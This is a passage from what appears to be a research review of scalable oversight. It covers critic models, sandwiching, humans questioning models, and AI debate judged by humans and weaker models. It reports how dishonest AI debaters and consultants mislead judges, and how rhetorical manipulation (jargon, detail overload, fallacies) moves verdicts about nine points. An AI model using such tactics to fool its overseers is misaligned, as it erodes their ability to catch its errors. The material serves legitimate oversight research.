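Reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments in the form, and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often. This helps explain why the teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone but were no more thorough. In this arrangement, the reviewers' skill was more useful for rejecting false alarms than for finding bugs the AI had missed. Less experienced reviewers might have been worse at rejecting false alarms, but the study did not test them.

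Critics also led reviewers to look again at work that had already passed. CriticGPT searched ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low marks to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures come from different sets of answers because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious ones, but picking those out is also how it helps reviewers.

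### Does the expert know something the algorithm doesn't?

An expert who is less accurate than an AI may still have information the AI lacks. Suppose a patient's outcome depends on X, which is available to both the doctor and the AI, and on U, which is available only to the doctor. A doctor who uses X poorly may have a worse record than the AI and still be the only source of information about U, so comparing their accuracy will not reveal what the doctor can add.

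Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can. If Y is the outcome and Ŷ the expert's judgment, the hypothesis that the expert adds nothing is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The hypothesis is that, among cases that look identical to the algorithm, the expert's judgments are unrelated to the outcome. To test this, researchers pair up cases with the same X and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgments. They then count the wrong judgments, and repeat the swapping and counting many times. If the expert knows nothing beyond X, the shuffled judgments should do about as well as the real ones. If the real ones beat nearly every shuffled version, the expert must be using other information.

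Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, which meant needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or coming back to hospital after being sent home.

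By this standard the doctors were right for 55% of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. The doctors were more cautious, admitting 99% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, while the rule would have admitted 73%.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. In most pairs a swap made no difference, because both patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision about both. In the other 44 pairs, swapping would have made the doctors' record worse in 42 and better in two. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the score's inputs, each of the 44 would have been a coin toss, and a result this favourable to them would have come up about once in 18 billion attempts.

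So the doctors knew something the algorithm didn't, even though they were less accurate. It may have been whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but do not count towards the score. A hospital could capture that fact without an expert's intuition by adding a question to a form. The test can't distinguish a doctor's skill from access to a fact that nobody gave the algorithm. It also doesn't show how to use the extra information, so a positive result means only that complementarity is possible.

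The same method could help an organisation decide whether to pay for expert overseers of a language model. Alur and colleagues note that X can be an algorithm's own prediction, so the organisation could pair answers in which the model was equally confident and swap the experts' verdicts within each pair. If the real verdicts did clearly better than the swapped ones, the experts would be detecting errors that the model's confidence did not reveal. Routing between lay raters and AI had mostly failed because it lacked such a signal.

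### Knowledge that a procedure cannot easily supply

The diagnostic trials gave experts little chance to use private information, because everyone read the same text, which already included the patient's history, examination and test results. GPT-4's 92% therefore measures how well it diagnoses a patient after clinicians have gathered and summarised the facts. In a clinic, a doctor also has to realise that the patient's account leaves something out, or that the main problem is not the one the patient came in with. Checking an answer against the case notes, as a protocol might require, will not reveal what is missing from the notes.

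The employee dataset had a gap of this sort, since it lacked the label needed to directly answer the question about who would leave. Although the brief said so, three of the eight experts and five of the twelve novices could not say afterwards whether the data included that label. A procedure could cover this gap with little effort by requiring the overseer to point to the column that records the outcome. But someone has to recognize the need for this check before it can go on a checklist, and on an unfamiliar task, perhaps nobody has yet.

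A meaningless result can be harder to catch than a missing fact, because nothing looks wrong. An accuracy of 90% looks like success unless the overseer knows that resignations are hard to predict and questions how the model achieved it. Ma and colleagues also gave participants a finished analysis to criticise without AI. Its correlations were practically zero (one was −0.005), but the text explained what a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20 participants, experts included, pointed out that the analysis had found nothing. Most did catch errors visible in the text itself, such as a decision to leave out everyone who had not adopted the tool under study.

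Novice overseers could probably follow a procedure that requires them to compare each claim with the number behind it, but they would have more trouble judging whether the number was believable. For familiar kinds of work, experts may be more useful writing such checks than carrying them out thousands of times. They may have to examine the outputs of new kinds of work themselves before they know which checks to write.

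## Can non-experts supervise a model by questioning it?

A novice can still question the AI when no expert has written the checks. Bowman and colleagues tested how well this works in 2022, in the first sandwiching experiment. They gave participants a 52-billion-parameter language model as an assistant and warned them not to rely on its answers. One group used it to answer exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the other used it to answer questions about a story they had no time to read.

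| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks, a clear case of complementarity, but the result comes from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth participant from each task. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, and sandwiching requires non-experts, which rules out people who already beat the model. The researchers also told participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers would rarely learn. This feedback seems to have taught participants little, since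 their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first half of the questions and the second.

Participants credited their success to how they questioned the model. On the exam questions, they asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the full question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions to check whether the model's answers were consistent. On the stories, one participant's most reliable method was to ask for a quotation and check it against the text.

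These methods can fail when the model is consistently wrong. One participant had to identify which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked the model for background, cleared the conversation, and then asked true-or-false questions about two of the options. Each reply favoured democratic leadership, so the participant chose it, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

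### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Part of the gain may have come from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts and found that accuracy on the exam questions was lower when conversations were longer. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The version published at the AAAI conference, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), adds that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

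The correlation doesn't show that questioning did any harm, because people probably ask more about harder questions. But some arithmetic shows how far deference alone could have taken them. Let k be the share of questions a person knows, w the model's accuracy on those questions, and u its accuracy on the rest. Then

person who defers when unsure: k + (1 − k)u

model alone: kw + (1 − k)u

gain over the model: k(1 − w)

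If people guessed at random among the four options whenever they didn't know the answer, their unaided score of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. If the model was right 57.2% of the time both on the questions they knew and on those they didn't, deferring to it on the ones they didn't know would have given them 75.6%. They scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on the questions people found hard, and people can't always tell whether they know an answer. Still, they could have reached this score without any skill at judging the model's arguments.

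The last line of the formula also shows that this advantage depends only on how often the model is wrong about things the person knows. If the model's accuracy on those questions rises to 95%, the gain falls from 18 points to about two, and if the model knows everything the person knows, there is no gain. The model could still be wrong about many other questions, but the person couldn't catch those errors with this strategy.

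Deference does not explain the results on the story questions as easily. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a conversation and accuracy on these questions. Participants could search the story for a quotation or a name the model had mentioned, so they had evidence besides the model's claims. Fact-checkers who saw quotations without the AI's verdict had a similar advantage.

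*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied newer models on 396 MMLU questions, more than half of them mathematics. People using Llama-3.1-8b, a small model, scored higher than the model alone on 44% of questions and lower on 39%. People using the stronger GPT-4o scored higher than it did alone on 15% and lower on 57%. Some of this difference was unavoidable, because nobody can improve on a model that always gets a question right.

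### What gets lost in conversation

The way people question a good model can also make its answers worse. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly 50 times out of 50, but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

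*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses in a study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, then tried to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Three models given the whole description named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants questioned the models themselves, the models named one in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of these participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group, most of whom used a search engine or their own knowledge, did better.

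Participants were poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions participants listed in their answers. Bean and colleagues studied patients seeking advice, not overseers, but an overseer who questions a model also needs to tell it what matters and recognise a good answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with experts who had only the internet. The novices outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. The novices also had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The result is good evidence for giving novices AI, but not for their skill in using it.

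### Questions people could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know, to test whether questioning works without prior knowledge. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right on three of each person's four questions. They knew that it was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the methods that Bowman's participants had recommended.

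Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. Always accepting the model's direct answer would have scored 75%, which was significantly better.

Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, but to reach 71% overall, they must have been wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. They rejected 37.5% of wrong answers and about 18% of right ones, which gives a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. They could tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, but not well enough to improve accuracy by overruling the model.

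Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see what had gone right. In 20, the model had argued for the correct answer this time. In 40, participants had caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Questioning therefore exposed some errors, but mostly because the model was inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or competently deceptive.

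Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a single round of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned test. They were significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Reading both arguments may have made people more sceptical of the model without helping them tell when it was wrong. Those who read both moved less towards the model's answer, but there was no clear sign that they held back more when it was wrong. Their probabilities were less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, because they put less trust in a model that was usually right. But the scepticism didn't noticeably reduce their accuracy where the model was right, so the method deserves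 a larger test.

### When checking makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Participants in that experiment had no outside source to check and spent only about seven minutes on each question. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers for several weeks and gave them 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

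| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Web research alone | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and guidance, then web research | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, accepted every time | 75% |

Hours of research did not improve on the accuracy of accepting GPT-4's answers. The figure for web research alone is imprecise, because the researchers did not assign the ten people in that group at random and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of these two people's searches to teach it their skill, but its accuracy did not improve.

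Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This is a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated failing to find contrary evidence as support for an answer. One wrote of a wrong answer about hearsay, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The pattern persisted among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

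A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so confirming them is weak evidence for its conclusion. Suppose each supporting claim checks out 95% of the time when the answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Someone who starts out 75% confident in the answer and independently confirms five such claims should multiply the odds by (0.95/0.90)⁵, which raises the probability only to about 80%. Anyone who ends up nearly certain has given the confirmed details too much weight. It would be more useful to look for a fact that would be true if the answer were right and false if it were wrong.

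GPT-4's guidance often failed to point people towards such facts. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Participants who received guidance moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as those who did not, but moved less towards its right ones. Guidance written by an expert might have worked better, but the experiment did not test this.

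People also grow more confident in false claims when no AI is involved. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. Searching online made people more likely to believe false ones. In one experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false. The cause may differ from the one in the AI case, since the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable sites. In both cases, though, telling people to do their own research was not enough to protect them.

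### What a protocol has to beat

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned the model scored 16 points higher than unaided people, but accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 20 points higher than unaided people. They therefore recommend comparing protocols not only with unaided people but also with open consultancy, in which the judge sees the AI's argument for the answer it chose. They knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Their negative results come from only two simple protocols, tested with lay judges and two-option questions, so they don't rule out success with a better protocol.

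Always deferring to the AI is hard to beat on accuracy, but it catches no errors. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 caught 72 wrong answers but also rejected about 100 right ones. That would be worthwhile if missing an error did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, as it might when the AI is approving changes to a hospital's drug orders. Studies should therefore report judges' accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, as well as overall.

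Sandwiching was designed to compare a model's performance under non-expert supervision with its performance under expert supervision, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still makes this comparison. The gap between the two shows how much room a protocol has to improve, but it could be small even if the non-experts contributed nothing, because the model might need little supervision.

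A fair test should also let judges know the AI's answer. Overseers usually see the output they are checking, and when they don't, they may guess what a capable model would answer. Someone judging whether a model's account of its own goals is truthful may already be inclined to believe it, because the model has been right about so much else. Recchia and colleagues suggest showing judges the model's ordinary answer before the protocol begins, to test whether the protocol can still change their minds when the model is wrong.

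## Does debate between AIs help a non-expert judge?

People who checked a single AI's answer often missed evidence against it. In a debate, a second AI looks for that evidence, because it wins only by showing the judge what is wrong with the first AI's case.

In the debate sessions run by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and gives a probability for each. Two debaters, each assigned one answer, write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge then responds, perhaps with a question or a point that one side still has to prove, and gives new probabilities. The debaters reply in turn, and the cycle repeats until the judge ends the session. The judge sees a round's speeches only when both are finished, because a debater defending a wrong answer often takes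 longer to write and the delay could reveal which answer is wrong.

The method assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. A liar has to keep every later statement consistent with the lie, while the opponent needs to expose only one contradiction. If the assumption holds, debaters do best by telling the truth, and developers could make AIs more truthful by training them to win debates. The assumption can fail if the judge doesn't understand the refutation or prefers the liar's style. Mathematicians have proved versions of the claim for idealised judges, but experiments are needed to show how human judges behave.

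### The first experiments

The earliest tests found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about short stories, and to pick passages that supported each answer. Judges had 90 seconds and could look at the story. They were more accurate when they saw the selected passages, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

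One possible reason was that the writers never answered each other. A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and selected passages were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more generously, the error rates were almost identical, at 13.7% and 13.3%.

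Michael and colleagues changed one important condition by never letting judges see the story. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, standing in for future AIs that argue better than the models of the time. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive.

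| Debaters | Judges without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate beat consultancy by ten points with human debaters and again with GPT-4 Turbo, but not with GPT-4. This seems to be because GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges usually caught it without an opponent's help. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

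Accuracy hides one weakness in these results. Michael and colleagues gave each judge the score

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but about −1.2 in the other three conditions. After consultancy, or after any session with GPT-4, the average judge would therefore have scored better by stopping immediately. The judges were right about three quarters of the time, but too sure of themselves when they were wrong, and the extra rounds cost them points.

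The judges in the 2024 experiment were also more skilled at the procedure than ordinary novices. They practiced for five weeks, and the researchers kept 21 of the original 30, based on how well their verdicts agreed with one another's and how good their explanations were. With this training, judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished transcript. People don't seem to need to be good at questioning an AI, at least in debate.

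### What the hidden story contributed

A judge who has never seen the story can learn a lot from a single quotation, even one chosen to mislead. In the 2024 experiment, judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with debate. Consultancy alone gave nearly two thirds of debate's improvement over unaided judges, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments around them. Parrish and colleagues' judges could already open the story, so debaters had less to offer them.

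Debates in the 2023 experiment worked better than consultancies with human consultants, though they used only 61% as much quoted text and showed judges only about 3.5% of the story. They worked better because the two sides chose different passages. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the honest side could quote it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence.

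Debate works when a short passage settles the question and the judge can understand the passage and knows it is genuine. The researchers who ran the 2024 experiment warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot in which its answer was right. They add that stronger models may know things from their training that no tool can easily cite or check.

### When judges lack knowledge, not a text

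Researchers at New York University tried to create a real gap in expertise by asking people who could not program to judge questions about code. Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. They could use a search engine but opened fewer than one website per session on average. The researchers ran two pilots, the first with GPT-4 Turbo and the second with Claude 3 Opus, both leading models in early 2024. Each pilot had five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies.

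The researchers dropped the project because they could not get the models to lie well. On easy questions, the models argued badly for wrong answers, and on harder ones they made mistakes whichever side they argued. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at deception. Giving the dishonest model a falsified record of the program's steps, to make its case more concrete, didn't help much. Judges also did so well with a single consultant that debate had little room to improve their results. The trial therefore leaves open whether a non-programmer could judge between two competent arguments about code, and it is not evidence against debate.

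In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants, all GPT-4o, could cite reference material that the judges could not read. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

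Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gain from debate was about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group but raised it from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy among sceptics was not statistically significant. The study had 448 sessions of each kind but only 68 judges, so the sessions provide less evidence than the same number of independent verdicts would. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change and put debate's overall lead at 4 to 10 points.

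The consultancy results show that a single advocate can mislead people even when the truth is more persuasive. Consultants changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when they contradicted a judge who was wrong, and 51% of the time when they contradicted a judge who was right. But more judges had started out right, so these consultants misled about 71 and corrected only 62. Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. With debate it was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

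### Unfamiliar science with nothing to quote

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the hardest test so far for human judges. The researchers collected 507 judgments on ten scientific and technical subjects, including mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and had no hidden text to quote. The researchers told judges not to look anything up.

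One question was about US policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the two AIs' conflicting claims to go on.

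Carro and colleagues made the debaters take such strong positions because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have argued for the same view in different words, much as the earlier models had failed to defend wrong answers about code. This requirement may have made some lies easier to reject, since many people know that Concorde existed.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts, with the voting results counted by group.

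| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people who judged alone. The rise is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final score, 53 right out of 92, is not clearly better than guessing, because 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven.

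The judges' changes of mind are better evidence. Nineteen judges went from wrong to right, and only four went from right to wrong. This is partly because more judges started out wrong, but those judges were also more likely to change their minds (35%, compared with 11% of those who started out right).

People in the two discussion experiments also read a debate and gave a verdict before they talked to anyone. Pooling them with the 92 judges gives 324, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Random guessing would produce a final score at least this high only about once in a thousand tries. The pooled gain of about ten points, to nine points above chance, is therefore a more reliable estimate than the larger gain in the main result.

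Consultancy did not help judges overall. It corrected 16 and misled 18, yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did with debate. Among people judging alone, debate finished about nine points ahead of consultancy, but in groups this small that gap could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges learned anything they could apply to other questions. For example, some judges read the debate about the 1970s policy and were then asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges who answered these other questions were right 58.4% of the time, close to the score of judges who answered the debated question, but again not clearly better than guessing.

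Accepting an honest AI's answer would have worked far better than any of these procedures. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got 85% of the questions right when asked directly. In the 2024 experiment with hidden stories, a model that could read the story scored 92.5%, while human judges of debates scored 88%. Debate's advocates could fairly reply that the method is meant for AIs whose honesty is in doubt. But none of these experiments compared debate with open consultancy, so they don't show that debate improves on an AI that is usually right.

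### Juries

To test juries, Carro and colleagues took people who had judged the same debate separately and later sorted them into 72 groups of three. They decided each group's answer both by majority vote and by weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence after the debate. With weighting, if two judges chose one answer with 40% confidence each and the third chose the other with 90%, the third judge's answer would win by 90 to 80.

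The weighted votes were right 65.3% of the time, the best human result in the study and clearly above guessing. The weighting itself added little, since it got 47 groups right and the simple majority got 45. Most of the benefit probably came from having three judges. If each judge is right with probability p and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

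p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 58.6%, this gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the simple majority achieved. Eleven such judges would reach about 72%. As with averaged forecasts, shared errors would probably reduce the gain in practice.

The judges' accuracy did not improve after they discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes; it went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion had made the Good Judgment Project's forecasters more accurate, but they could bring each other news articles and other evidence. These judges had all read the same debate and could not look anything up, so they had little new information to share.

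Confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept. In a pooled sample of Carro and colleagues' judges, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence, which made up 28% of the total. Confidence was a better guide in the 2024 experiment, where keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but it would need enough questions with known answers to check that confident verdicts are more likely to be right in its own work.

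Debate was less dependable when weaker AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Juries of models did not reliably help either. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from true or false beliefs about the subject, then put them in groups of three and made them agree on a verdict. Their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

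### What rhetoric does to verdicts

A debater can also try to win without giving better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much this changes people's verdicts. Each of 369 judges read one six-turn debate about a detective story they had not seen. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many of the story's original readers had thought guilty.

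In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side might overload the judge with unnecessary detail, use legal or forensic jargon, rely on logical fallacies, or keep returning to its first framing of the case. The researchers rewrote the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others so they could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of truth.

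Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). According to the fitted model, judges would choose the first speaker 61% of the time without manipulation, 69% if the first speaker used it, and 52% if the second speaker did. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

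An effect this large would matter a lot where debate helps judges only slightly. Carro and colleagues' judges finished nine points above guessing. If manipulation shifted their verdicts by as much, and only the dishonest debater used it, almost all of that margin would disappear. If both sides used it equally well, it might not affect accuracy. A developer that trained AIs to win debates would therefore need to know whether the AIs were learning better arguments or better rhetoric.

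The 8.6-point effect may be larger than an ordinary manipulative argument would achieve. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and changed none in the opposite direction. They also told the models which techniques to use. A trained debater might never discover these techniques, or might find more effective ones.

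Speaking order had a larger effect than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Across all 369 verdicts they were right about 51% of the time, and the 72 judges who read a debate without manipulation did no better. The researchers had chosen difficult rivals and had no comparison group of judges who saw no debate, so the result doesn't show that debate was useless. But judges did only about as well as they would have by guessing, even though the debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts.

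Judges had some success when they focused on physical evidence. In one story, a guest's pointed heels had left marks in a carpet near a missing necklace, while another guest had coat pockets large enough to hide it. Among judges who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. The pattern didn't hold in every story, so it is only weak evidence that a protocol might help by asking judges what physical evidence supports each side.

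Noticing the manipulation only partly protected judges. The 88 judges who could later identify the side that used it had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges of manipulated debates. They were no more accurate, however, because that side was sometimes telling the truth. About 49% of judges also reported manipulation in the unaltered debates, where there was none, compared with 55% in the altered ones.

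### Which kind of expertise failed to help?

Liu and colleagues asked judges to rate their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the bias that their debate exploited. None of the four reliably made judges more accurate or harder to manipulate. Judges who knew detective stories well were less accurate than those who did not (42% against 58%), but with so many comparisons this difference may be due to chance.

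None of these is domain expertise. Debating experience is closer to procedural skill, and knowing about a bias is knowledge of how people go wrong. Familiarity with detective stories comes nearest, but it doesn't include any knowledge of who took this particular necklace. The ratings also came from the judges themselves, and nobody tested whether they were accurate. A pharmacologist might still spot empty jargon about a drug interaction where a layman would be impressed. None of these debate experiments tested this by having a specialist and a novice judge the same argument.

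## How much depends on the judge and how much on the protocol?

Giving a specialist and a novice the same argument to judge is much easier when both judges are AI models. Researchers can have a weak model and a strong one judge the same answer with and without the transcript, which covers all four combinations. Using models is also cheaper, so experiments can be much larger. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used about five million model calls, while the debate experiments with people collected hundreds of verdicts each.

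The drawback is that model judges provide weaker evidence about human overseers. A stronger model usually knows more, reasons better and follows instructions more closely, so using one changes domain expertise and procedural skill together. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, and that a person overseeing a far more capable AI may fail in quite different ways. In Carro and colleagues' study, the same debates helped human judges but not most of the weaker model judges. The comparison is most realistic when a lab uses its previous model to judge the next one, because the weaker model is then the actual overseer.

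### Four judges and nine tasks

The 2024 study was the first broad comparison of this kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for answers to 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. In some sets, the questions were about a text that the debaters could see but the judge could not, as in the earlier debate experiments. In the others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

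Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so this was a low bar. Answering the question directly, with no help, was harder to beat. When there was a hidden text, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When there was none, the text-only questions gave these results:

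| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The researchers' explanation is that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from arguments made by copies of itself. Changing the details of the protocol had little effect. Three rounds of debate worked no better than one, and choosing the most persuasive of four draft arguments didn't help either.

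The study also looked at cases in which the AI argued for the answer it preferred. In open consultancy, judges were about as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. In debate, where the AI faced an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same, except on the hidden-text tasks, where open consultancy did better.

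### What one critique adds

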